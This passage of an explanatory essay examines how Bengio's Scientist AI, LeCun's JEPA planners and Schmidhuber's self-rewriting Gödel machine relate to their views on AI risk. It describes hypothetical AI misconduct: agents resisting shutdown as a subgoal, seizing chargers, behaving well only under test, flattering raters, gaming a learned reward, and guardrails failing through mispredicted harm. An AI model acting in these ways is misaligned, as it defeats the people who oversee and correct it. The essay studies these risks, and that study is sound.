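The network chooses each step with probability proportional to its flow. It reaches "rain alone" with probability 13/20 × 12/13 = 0.6 and "sprinkler alone" with probability 7/20 × 6/7 = 0.3. For "both," the two routes add up to 13/20 × 1/13 + 7/20 × 1/7 = 0.1. These probabilities are proportional to the rewards of 12, 6 and 2. Real problems have too many points to list, so a neural network estimates the flows, and training corrects the estimates wherever they don't balance.

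### GPT-4 and the missing piece

Before 2023, Bengio thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. He had already read the main argument for worrying about it in a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman systems whose aims differ from theirs. Bengio writes that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a distant future, and he kept trying to give neural networks system 2 abilities. Since he knew the argument for years without being alarmed by it, the argument alone probably doesn't explain why his view changed.

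When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found incoherent answers, which suggested that system 2 was still a long way off. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 he saw clear progress on system 2. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved it mostly with more computing power and longer training or better data. Yet several researchers, including him, had argued in papers that networks needed new ingredients to reason.

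He had also been working for more than two years on a new way to train large networks that might close the system 2 gap. His essay does not name the method, but GFlowNets fit both the date and the purpose. He therefore had two reasons to expect the gap to close. Scale was already narrowing it, and if scale stopped working, the new training method might close what remained. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, with 90 percent confidence. He thought superhuman AI would follow automatically because, as Hinton also argues, digital systems can share what they learn much faster than people can.

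Bengio's inference to short timelines depends on system 2 reasoning having been the main thing AI lacked. Anyone who thinks AI also needs something else, as LeCun does, can accept everything Bengio saw in GPT-4 and keep a longer timeline. GPT-4 also counted against part of Bengio's own program, because he seems to have been wrong about what it would take to improve system 2 reasoning, though he was right that it was the ability to watch.

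The program wasn't necessary for reaching this estimate either. Hinton, who had no system 2 agenda, reached roughly the same range at about the same time, so the figure looks partly like a shared reaction to the same chatbots. Bengio's research does explain why he tested ChatGPT's reasoning first and why GPT-4 made such a difference to him. He has since been less definite. On a World Economic Forum podcast in early 2026, he called himself "agnostic" about whether really dangerous abilities were years, a decade or two decades away.

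### Why he blames the way developers train AI

Short timelines make any danger from AI more urgent, but they are not evidence that the danger exists. In 2023 Bengio began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He now explains the problem by the two stages of model training. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) starts with the stage in which models learn to imitate human writing. The people who wrote that text had goals, and wanting to survive is one of its constant themes, so a model that imitates it may pick up similar tendencies.

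The next stage, reinforcement learning, makes whatever behavior scored well more likely, including flattery if human raters enjoy being flattered. It also produces systems that pursue goals. Here Bengio uses the same argument from subgoals as Hinton, which comes from earlier writers on AI safety. He presents this whole account as a set of hypotheses. It is hard to tell how much each stage contributes, because the most advanced models have gone through both.

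If unwanted goals come from how developers train AI, though, a different kind of training might prevent them.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out such an alternative and called it Scientist AI. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and do nothing except report probabilities. One part, the world model, would generate theories that explain the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is:

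*P*(theory | data) ∝ *P*(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

A theory that needs ten extra bits has a prior probability 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times lower, so it has to explain the data much better than its rivals to make up for that.

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, wants to use it first as a guardrail, a check on what other AI systems propose to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the guardrail has three theories about the patch:

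| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as described | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| It conflicts with some older programs | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| It lets attackers in | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.102 |

If people have set the limit at 0.05, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would put the risk at 0.01 and allow the patch. Nearly nine-tenths of the estimated risk comes from the least likely theory, which is why Bengio wants a system that takes unlikely theories into account.

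In the same example, the guardrail would wrongly allow the patch if it gave the third theory a weight below about 4 percent, because the average would then drop under the limit. The system also can't add up every possible theory in practice, so it has to approximate the average, for instance by sampling some of the theories. With 20 random samples, there is about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) that it would never draw the third theory and would allow the patch. More samples and a lower limit would both help, but more samples would take more computing power and a lower limit would block more harmless actions.

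Honesty needs a further step, because a system that learns from text could just repeat what people say. If someone has written that AI will never surpass humans, the data would record only that this person wrote it. The system then has to estimate from all its evidence whether the statement is true. "If we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety," Bengio told Wiblin in the interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

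Much of this comes from Bengio's earlier research. The theories consist of statements that each connect a few causes, as in the 2020 paper, and GFlowNets are one proposed way to sample them. LawZero's latest design still has a fast system 1 mode and a slower system 2 mode that proposes a chain of statements and checks each one. But Bengio no longer wants the system to be an agent. In 2017 he thought an agent's rewards might teach a network what to attend to, whereas Scientist AI must never be rewarded for the effects its answers have on the world.

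Bengio hopes eventually to build agents on a non-agentic foundation. In the short term, LawZero plans to build the guardrail by adapting an existing language model. It would then train a Scientist AI from scratch. Bengio said on the World Economic Forum podcast that the final stage would be full AI systems, including agents.

### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero's main result so far is mathematical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would probably cause serious harm even with a guardrail in place:

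*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group whose errors are about the same size, before training favors some predictors over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply that fraction. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that share at most a hundredfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

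Those figures are only illustrative, because the researchers argue that *R* and *C* are small without measuring either. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by accident. *C* should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Critics of such designs worry that a system might still develop its own goals as a by-product of learning to predict well. The researchers reply that a system with such goals would have to keep giving wrong answers about harm, which would raise its error. But they concede that it could hold beliefs it cannot express in words, a problem their method only partly solves.

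The proof does not rule out honest mistakes, so a guardrail could still let the harmful patch through because it had overlooked the third theory. It also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. There is a list of requirements for the step that separates "someone wrote this" from "this is true", but no finished algorithm. As of early 2025, researchers had tried GFlowNets and similar methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than those of the leading AI companies. Bengio's detailed argument that a safe design is possible so far rests far more on theory than on tests of a working system.

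### Could someone turn a predictor into an agent?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to reach a certain goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio had noticed the same weakness in chatbots in 2023, when a program called AutoGPT turned a language model into an agent with little effort, and it was one of his reasons for alarm. His team proposes having a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for risk, together with security measures, laws and treaties. A copy that someone steals or deliberately runs without the check would have no such protection, so the technical plan also depends on laws and treaties.

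Predictions can also affect the world without any agent. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may help her win. The team proposes asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which removes any opportunity to steer events. However, the forecast may then be wrong for the real world, where people do see it.

Competition from agents may be harder to deal with. Companies want systems that do the work, and a system that only answers questions will earn less. A guardrail avoids some of this problem because companies could add it to the agents they already have. But Bengio and his co-authors say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a smarter agent could find a way around it. So LawZero would have to keep up with the leading companies or persuade them to build the guardrail themselves.

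The team hopes its approach will need less data than current ones, and cites the board game Go. The rules fit on a page, and a program that knew them could generate its own practice games and become better than any human. But the programmers knew those rules from the start. The team admits that methods based on a world model have generally done less well when the system has to learn that model, as Scientist AI would.

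### Optimism and alarm in 2026

In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to solve the problem, but was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He credited a line of thinking at LawZero rather than a single breakthrough, and admitted that few others concerned with catastrophic risk shared his optimism. That is a reason for caution about his claim, since inventors often overrate their own inventions.

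By autumn Bengio sounded much darker. In an interview in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he described a future where AI no longer needs people to get things done in the physical world, with the destruction of humanity as one extreme outcome. On 8 October he published an open letter asking researchers at the leading companies whether they wanted to join an effort that "may be pushing humanity towards the brink." In the same letter (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*), he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. He added that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people.

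A researcher can grow more confident in his solution while the outlook gets worse. The chance of a good outcome by this route is roughly the probability that a safe design is possible, multiplied by the probability that someone finishes it and uses it in time. With invented numbers, if the first rose from 0.2 to 0.8 while the second fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the product would drop from 0.10 to 0.08.

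Bengio's research most clearly informs his reasoning about how soon superintelligence will come and which methods will produce it, because he says that progress on system 2 changed his estimate. His fear that agents will escape control comes mainly from other people's arguments, which he had known since 2019, but his hope of preventing it comes directly from his own research on reasoning and probability. His research plays no part in his reasons for thinking that a machine takeover would be bad.

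## How LeCun went from energy-based models to safety by design

Bengio hopes to make AI safe by leaving goals out of it, at least at first, while LeCun wants to build them in. LeCun thinks people can control a machine that acts only to satisfy objectives its engineers wrote, and he has a design for one.

LeCun's best-known invention is the convolutional network, which recognizes images by passing the same small filters over every part of a picture. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says that automatic brakes using such networks cut frontal collisions in Europe by 40 percent, and that this made him proud. He also says he had spent at least ten years trying to get networks to understand the world by predicting video, and that he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked on text. Learning from video, the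 problem he cared about, was still unsolved when language models succeeded at one that hadn't much interested him.

### Low energy for things that fit together

An energy function takes two things, *x* and *y*, and gives a single number, *F*(*x*, *y*), which is low when they fit together and high when they don't. In 1994 LeCun and four colleagues described a system of this kind for checking signatures written on a pen tablet. Two copies of one network each turned a signature into a list of numbers. If the lists were close, the same person had probably written both signatures.

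To answer a question with an energy function, a computer searches for the answer with the lowest score:

*ŷ* = the *y* that minimizes *F*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose *x* is a video of a cup sliding off a table. A clip in which the cup falls might have an energy of 0.3 and a clip in which it hovers an energy of 6, so the search keeps the falling cup. The energies don't have to be probabilities. A language model can give every word a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Bengio's GFlowNets aim to produce every good explanation in the right proportion, whereas LeCun usually looks only for the one with the lowest energy.

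Training has to lower the energy of matching pairs without also lowering the energy of mismatched ones. If the network produced the same list of numbers for every signature, all the energies would be zero, which LeCun calls collapse. Contrastive methods prevent this by showing the network mismatched pairs and raising their energy, and he names Hinton's Boltzmann machine as the earliest example. He prefers methods that limit how many pairs can have low energy, because the number of mismatched examples that contrastive methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the representation.

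### Predicting what matters and ignoring the rest

The joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, applies this idea to prediction. One network, the encoder, turns the present *x* into an abstract representation *s*ₓ, and another does the same for the future *y*. A predictor then tries to get from the first representation to the second:

*E*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = distance between *s*ᵧ and Pred(*s*ₓ, *z*)

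The extra variable *z* represents whatever the present does not determine. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the example of a car approaching a fork in the road. The representation can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the trees and the texture of the sidewalk, while *z* records which branch the car takes.

In this example with invented numbers, −1 means the car went left and +1 means it went right. The predictor gives −0.9 for one value of *z* and +0.9 for the other. If the car goes left, the squared errors are 0.01 and 3.61, so the system picks the first value and the energy is low. A predictor without *z* would have to give a single answer. Its safest guess would be 0, which means the car drives straight into the divider. For the same reason, networks that predict video pixel by pixel tend to produce blurry images.

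Collapse is a danger here too, because a constant representation is very easy to predict. Training therefore favors representations that keep as much information as possible while remaining predictable, and it limits how much information *z* can carry. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume and ignores the positions of individual molecules.

### The 2022 design and its planning rule

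LeCun's 2022 paper turns the predictor into the world model of an agent. He presented it as a position paper and claimed no priority for its ideas, almost all of which other people had already put forward. The agent chooses what to do as follows:

1. A perception module turns what the sensors report into a representation of the present state, *s*₀.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
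3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a score for "discomfort."
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
6. The agent carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again.

Control engineers have long used this procedure with hand-written models, while LeCun wants the machine to learn the model. The machine can also learn part of the cost, but the "intrinsic cost," which contains the agent's basic drives, is hard-wired. LeCun wrote that it must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors."

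In 2022 he mentioned safety guardrails only once. Slides from July 2023 (LeCun, 2023) already call the design "Objective-Driven AI," and LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, divides the cost into a task objective and guardrail objectives. If *T* is the task cost of the final state and *G* the guardrail cost of each state on the way, the agent picks the actions that minimize

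*T*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ)

For a long task, the system would plan on several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level's objective would be to reduce the distance to Paris, and its plan would give the level below a smaller task, getting to the airport. The plan at that level would be to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails would apply at every level. LeCun left open how the machine should learn to break up a task like this.

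### Three reasons for not worrying

LeCun has been dismissive of existential risk for years. In June 2023, Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that he had called the threat "preposterously ridiculous." Behind such remarks are three arguments that people often run together:

- **Language models are not the road to human-level AI.** They lack a model of the physical world and do not plan by searching for good actions. This comes straight from his research program.
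- **A planner with built-in guardrails can act only within them.** This depends on his program even more, because it describes the machine he wants to build.
- **Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.** Someone who had never heard of JEPA could believe this.

LeCun's argument about language models can only be a reason to expect the risk later, because he also says there is "no question" that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. In 2024 he added that we should welcome this. If he is right that machines will surpass us, his long-run case for safety depends on guardrails and on machines having no ambition.

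### How a guardrail can fail

The planning rule compares predicted costs, and the agent has no access to the true ones until it has acted. Suppose it is choosing between two plans:

| Plan | Task cost | Harm the model predicts | Total the planner sees | True harm | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The planner picks A. Its guardrail works as the engineers intended, but the world model didn't predict the harm, so the guardrail gives A a penalty of zero. Making the guardrail a hundred times stricter wouldn't change the choice, because the penalty would still be zero.

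A world model that represented its own uncertainty would do better. If it assigned the harm a probability *p*, the expected cost of plan A would be 1 + 10*p*, and the planner would switch to B once *p* exceeded 0.3. Weighting harm ten times as heavily would lower that threshold to 0.03. LeCun's 2024 slides allow for this kind of planning, using either the average or the worst case. Worst-case planning is more cautious, but almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, so a planner that guarded against every possible disaster would do very little.

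Searching through more plans can make missed harms more of a problem. Choromanska (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, tested a driving system that compared either 256 or 8,192 possible routes. If, hypothetically, one route in a thousand contained a harm the model missed, a set of 256 would include at least one such route about 23 percent of the time, and a set of 8,192 almost always would. A plan often scores better when the model misses its harm, so the search will tend to favor that plan. In the actual test, though, comparing more routes improved the score that included safety, from 67.3 to 72.9. More search helps as long as the model's errors are rare or mild enough.

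The guardrail can also fail when the prediction is right. Because the rule adds the two costs, a big enough gain on the task can outweigh a violation. If plan B had a task cost of 12, the planner would choose A even after correctly predicting a harm of 10, because A's total of 11 is less than 12. To prevent this, the guardrail has to be a strict limit, and engineers then have to decide what the agent does when every available plan breaks it.

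LeCun himself noticed another weakness. In the 2022 design, the parts of the intrinsic cost are fixed, but a module called the configurator sets their weights for each task. If it reduced the weight of harm from 1 to 0.1, a predicted harm of 10 would count as 1, and the agent would again choose plan A, with a total cost of 2. LeCun warned that complicated adjustments of this sort could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. Engineers could prevent the configurator from adjusting the guardrails, which seems an obvious improvement, but this would not correct a wrong prediction.

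### Russell and Byrnes on fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* had failed to alarm Bengio in 2019, would object even to a planner with a perfect world model. He argues that the danger comes from giving a powerful machine any fixed objective. People can't write down everything they care about, and a machine that optimizes hard will sacrifice whatever they left out. For example, suppose a planner runs a city's water supply and is penalized for shortages and contamination but not for damage to the river. It would drain the river to prevent the smallest shortage, without malice or any error in its predictions.

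A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist being changed or switched off, because either could prevent it from achieving that objective. Russell illustrates this with the line "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," and Hinton uses the same argument about subgoals.

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot calculates that an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to its owner. Acting immediately has an expected value of −5, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot lets an owner who knows the answer decide, the owner will allow the action only when it is good, which gives an expected value of 5. If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth 10, asking adds nothing to the expected value it calculates, and lowers it if the owner might say no. LeCun's design allows the planner to be uncertain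 about the world, but not about its intrinsic cost.

LeCun could reply that once people see the river falling, they will add a guardrail for it, much as legislatures pass new laws when companies find new ways to do damage. That is reasonable if the damage shows up early and people can still change the system. His word "immutable" is a little awkward here, because he meant that neither learning nor outsiders should alter the intrinsic cost, and someone would have to alter it to add the guardrail.

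Steven Byrnes is a safety researcher who shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how future AI will work. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) points out that the drives LeCun proposed include hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot driven to keep its battery full has a reason to take control of the charger, because people might not recharge it. Leaving these drives out wouldn't solve the problem, he argues, since useful aims such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive.

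The list also includes kinder drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and disliking human pain. LeCun did not explain how to program them, so Byrnes made a guess. People could label videos by how happy the humans in them look, train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. An AI with that drive might strap people to beds and keep them on heroin, and get a top score because they smile and seem grateful. The frozen network would have to score situations unlike any in its training data, and the planner would actively search for those it overrates. The learned part of the cost, which estimates how future situations will score, could fail in the same way.

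Byrnes says he had to guess at the details, but his main point doesn't depend on them. Nobody had shown which intrinsic cost would make such an agent both capable and safe. He doesn't think the gap is permanent, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his essay, suggests changes to the architecture that might close it. But Byrnes rejects the excuse that an early sketch can leave safety for later. He writes that if someone proposed breeding a new intelligent species and devoted a few vague sentences to whether it would care about people, the sensible response would be to stop until that was settled.

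### Are guardrails like the safety of jet engines?

LeCun answers such worries with the comparison he made in Seoul between building AI and building jets. Engineers built jet engines without first proving they would be safe, then found out what broke and improved them until people could cross oceans on two of them without worrying. He has also said that aligning AI will be manageable, but that any claim about alignment is speculation until somebody has a design for human-level AI, so his own claim must be speculation too.

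The comparison is good on one point, since it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it works, and a lot of early worry about any technology turns out to concern the wrong parts. It is weaker on testing. A turbine blade cracks at the same temperature on a test stand as in the air, but a planner chooses actions by their predicted consequences. If its world model includes the testers, misbehaving in front of them has different predicted consequences from misbehaving later, so a good test result is less informative about how the planner will behave in service.

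Jets also became safe partly because people learned from fatal crashes. After a loss of control over AI, there might be no one able to apply the lesson. LeCun answers that AI improves gradually, so the early failures will be small. The dispute is therefore about whether dangerous systems will fail in minor, visible ways before they can fail in a major one, a question that the theory of energy functions does not settle.

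### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because humans happen to have both. In their view, evolution gave our ancestors a survival instinct and a concern with rank, but AI did not evolve, so it will have such drives only if somebody puts them there.

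LeCun's architecture fits this argument well because it keeps knowledge and motives in separate modules, so improving the world model doesn't add new motives to the cost module. But many people who fear AI also accept that intelligence and motives are separate. By the same reasoning, intelligence doesn't make a machine kind, and a machine could seek control as a subgoal without any urge to dominate, as in Hinton's carbon dioxide example.

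LeCun's list of drives complicates his position. Besides hunger, it includes an agent's satisfaction at "influencing the state of the world," which he suggested as a way to motivate the agent to act. This drive is not a lust for power, but a designer who wanted to keep machines free of anything like one would probably not start with it.

LeCun has a friendlier picture of how superior machines would behave. He told Manyika that AI systems will be like a staff of research assistants, and that even if they are smarter than we are, "we will still be their boss," because people use these tools to help themselves. That explains why people would want to stay in charge, but not why they would succeed. Human assistants take orders because they need a salary, obey the law and often like their work. In LeCun's 2022 design, only the cost module could make an AI system take orders.

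### What he predicted about language models

LeCun has made enough dated claims about language models to compare with what happened.

| Date | LeCun's claim | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Giving such a model a goal as it runs is "essentially impossible" | People give agents goals in ordinary sentences, and the agents pursue them through long series of actions |
| March 2024 | They are not good at reasoning, planning or math | AI wins mathematical olympiads and proves new theorems |
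| March 2024 | They are not good at using tools such as search engines and calculators | Agents use both routinely, and write and run their own programs |
| March 2024 | They are not controllable, and nobody can make them factual or non-toxic | Models still make things up and sometimes break rules, but developers have made them much more reliable |
| March 2024 | AI cannot learn to drive in 20 hours or to clear a dinner table as a child does | LeCun made the same complaint in April 2026 |

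The first claim has held up worst, because LeCun was describing language models with a goal when he said in October 2026 that the agents behind the Hugging Face hack were doing what people had asked.

In 2024 he also gave a mathematical reason for calling these models "doomed." If each new word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability

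*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per word, an answer of 100 words would be correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 words about once in 23,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. The formula doesn't apply to a model that can detect a wrong step and go back, or to a system that can check its results. If only 5 percent of such a system's attempts at a proof succeed, 100 independent attempts will include a correct one more than 99 percent of the time.

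LeCun knows this, and told Manyika that systems which generate many answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs," though they search in a primitive way. He had also qualified his claim in 2024 by saying that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign." But the redesign he recommended was to abandon generative models and, for the most part, reinforcement learning, and developers made their progress by combining the two. It seems fair to count this as a failed prediction, even if today's systems search more than those he criticized.

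He has since made some concessions, but his conclusion has hardly changed. LeCun (2026) begins *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the olympiad but can't clean a house. Brown University (2026) reported that at the same event he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." In July he was still describing them as a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

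One of LeCun's supporting numbers did change. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. In 2026 his figures were 110 trillion bytes for the child and 90 trillion for the model, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio fell because training sets had grown and he had cut his estimate of what each optic nerve fiber carries from ten bytes a second to one. The comparison never measured how much a child or a model learns from the data, and the volumes are now similar.

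LeCun's record of correct and incorrect predictions supports part of his view. He explained to Manyika that computers can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own attempts, but that grading is much harder for a conversation or work in a messy kitchen. Language models have advanced furthest where results are easy to check. He was wrong to treat reasoning and mathematics as further examples of what language models could not do.

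### What JEPA systems have done

LeCun's alternative has made progress, but on much smaller problems. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a system that learns its world model and its choice of actions together. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on tasks that require long plans. It also planned 32 times faster. These are large gains, but the system still failed more than half of the long tasks.

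For driving, Choromanska found that existing JEPA world models were either accurate but needed a lot of compute, or needed little compute but weren't good enough for planning. Her improved version made planning 100 times faster. Given a true future view of the road as its goal, typically 20 meters ahead, it compared 8,192 routes and ended up within 2.8 meters of the goal on average, which is probably worse than an ordinary human driver would do.

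The programmer Benjamin Bai rebuilt one of these models, LeWorldModel, to play *Super Mario Bros.* Bai (2026) reports in *LeMario* that it predicted the next few moments of the game well and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. When he moved the goal further away, Mario could not reliably get over the first big obstacle. One amateur's version is weak evidence about the method, but it shows that a machine can predict well and still plan badly, and LeCun's safety argument depends on it doing both well.

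LeCun says that AMI Labs' agents should understand any environment, accomplish new tasks without training and be "controllable and safe." But the planning results in his slides come from research models such as LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2, which learned from a million hours of video. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes current JEPA models as brittle, citing preprints from LeCun's circle. None of these systems is capable enough to show whether guardrails would work in a machine smarter than its designers.

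### What a wrong prediction would change

If language models reach human-level AI, LeCun's first argument is false. His guardrail argument might still be true of his planners, but it would not apply to the machines people were using. He also said in 2024 that language models are not controllable and that safety has to come "by design, not by fine-tuning," so a reader who believed him would have good reason to be frightened if those models became superintelligent. His claim about dominance would not be affected, because it never depended on which method led to human-level AI.

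If the JEPA program failed, LeCun's guardrail argument would have no machine to apply to. If it succeeded, human-level AI would be closer, and he could no longer cite the missing breakthroughs as a reason for calm. His case for calm would then depend entirely on whether the guardrails were right.

LeCun passes the reasoning test on three of the four questions about risk, more than Hinton or Bengio does. He uses his research program to argue about when human-level AI will come, which methods will produce it and whether people can control it, but the program gives him no argument about whether machine succession would be bad. But his confidence about today's AI comes from other sources. According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He had told his Harvard audience not to rely on that kind of safety.

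## How Schmidhuber went from self-improving AI to accepting machine successors

LeCun wants engineers to make an AI system's basic drives unchangeable. Schmidhuber's 2003 design, by contrast, lets a machine rewrite any part of its own software, even its goal, once it has proved that the rewrite would help. He had been working on recursive self-improvement since his 1987 diploma thesis.

The thesis built on genetic programming, in which a computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that work best. Schmidhuber wanted the computer to also improve its method of changing the programs. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) recalls that computing was then about 100 million times more expensive than it is now. The note is partly a claim to priority, which he often argues about, but it also shows how little his central question has changed in almost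 40 years.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learners that could modify themselves freely. At intervals, a learner checked whether its rate of reward had risen since each change, and it undid the changes that had not helped. This method worked in experiments, but the learner could identify a bad change only after making it. Schmidhuber's later design was meant to determine beforehand whether a change would help.

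### Curiosity as a reward for learning

A self-improving machine needs something to learn from even when nobody gives it a task. Schmidhuber has worked on this problem since 1990 under the name "artificial curiosity". *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) starts from the link between prediction and compression. A machine that can predict its observations can store them in fewer bits, because it only has to record what it got wrong. For instance, Newton's law of gravity greatly shortens a record of falling apples.

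The machine keeps a model that compresses everything it has observed so far, and it keeps trying to improve that model. Its curiosity reward is the number of bits an improvement saves:

*r* = *C*(old model, history) − *C*(new model, history)

*C* is the length of the compressed history in bits. Both models have to compress the same history, because otherwise new observations would add to the length and hide the progress. Another part of the system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some invented numbers show what it would come to prefer:

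| What the machine observes | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern it is beginning to understand | 1,000 | 940 | 60 |
| The same pattern, nearly mastered | 702 | 700 | 2 |
| A dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| White noise on a screen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The machine can already predict everything in the dark room, and the noise contains no pattern, so both are boring. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, which could have kept a machine in front of the noise forever. In the later version, the machine moves on to whatever it can learn next. He thinks the same drive explains why people do science, make art and laugh at jokes.

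Schmidhuber reported experiments in which curiosity also helped machines earn more reward on ordinary tasks. For the purposes of the theory, he ignored the possibility that curiosity might be harmful.

### Universal AI

Marcus Hutter, who later wrote about AI risk, worked in Lugano on one of Schmidhuber's grants. He asked what an ideal agent would do if it had unlimited computing power. His answer was AIXI, an agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations. Like Bengio's Scientist AI, it halves the weight for each extra bit of length. It then chooses the actions with the highest weighted average reward across all the programs.

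Suppose two programs fit everything the agent has seen. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 4 for pressing a lever. The other is 13 bits long and predicts −20. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the weighted average reward is (8 × 4 − 20) / 9, or about 1.3, and the agent presses the lever. Scientist AI would only report the probabilities and would not press the lever.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber called this theory a "yardstick for any future approach to general AI." Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Hutter's limited version considers only programs up to a chosen length, but there are more than 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word.

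### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

Hutter's limited version also searches for good programs by a fixed method that it can't speed up. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine whose software is all open to revision. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine's software likewise contains a description of that same software, and it works like this:

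1. Someone supplies a utility function, *u*, which gives a score to the machine's possible futures. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The programmers install an ordinary problem solver, which starts work immediately. They also install a proof searcher and a list of axioms that describe the hardware, the software, the environment and *u*.
3. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the software, together with attempted proofs about them.
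4. It looks for a proof that *u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching).
5. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Until then, the software stays as it is.

The comparison in step 4 keeps the machine from accepting the first small improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite has an expected utility of 104. If continuing to search has an expected utility of 106, because a better rewrite will probably turn up soon, the machine should keep searching. If continuing has an expected utility of only 103, it should make the rewrite. Since the value of searching already includes whatever the search might find later, Schmidhuber could prove that any rewrite the machine carries out is the best choice available, as far as can be derived from its axioms.

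The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one. It therefore could not adopt a rewrite that only gave it huge imaginary rewards.

### Why the proofs are so hard to find

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So a rewrite might be useful even if no proof of that exists, and the machine would have to ignore it. This didn't trouble Schmidhuber, because he thought humans couldn't do much in such a case either. But programmers rarely prove that a change will help. They try it and undo it if it doesn't, as his own learning programs did in the 1990s.

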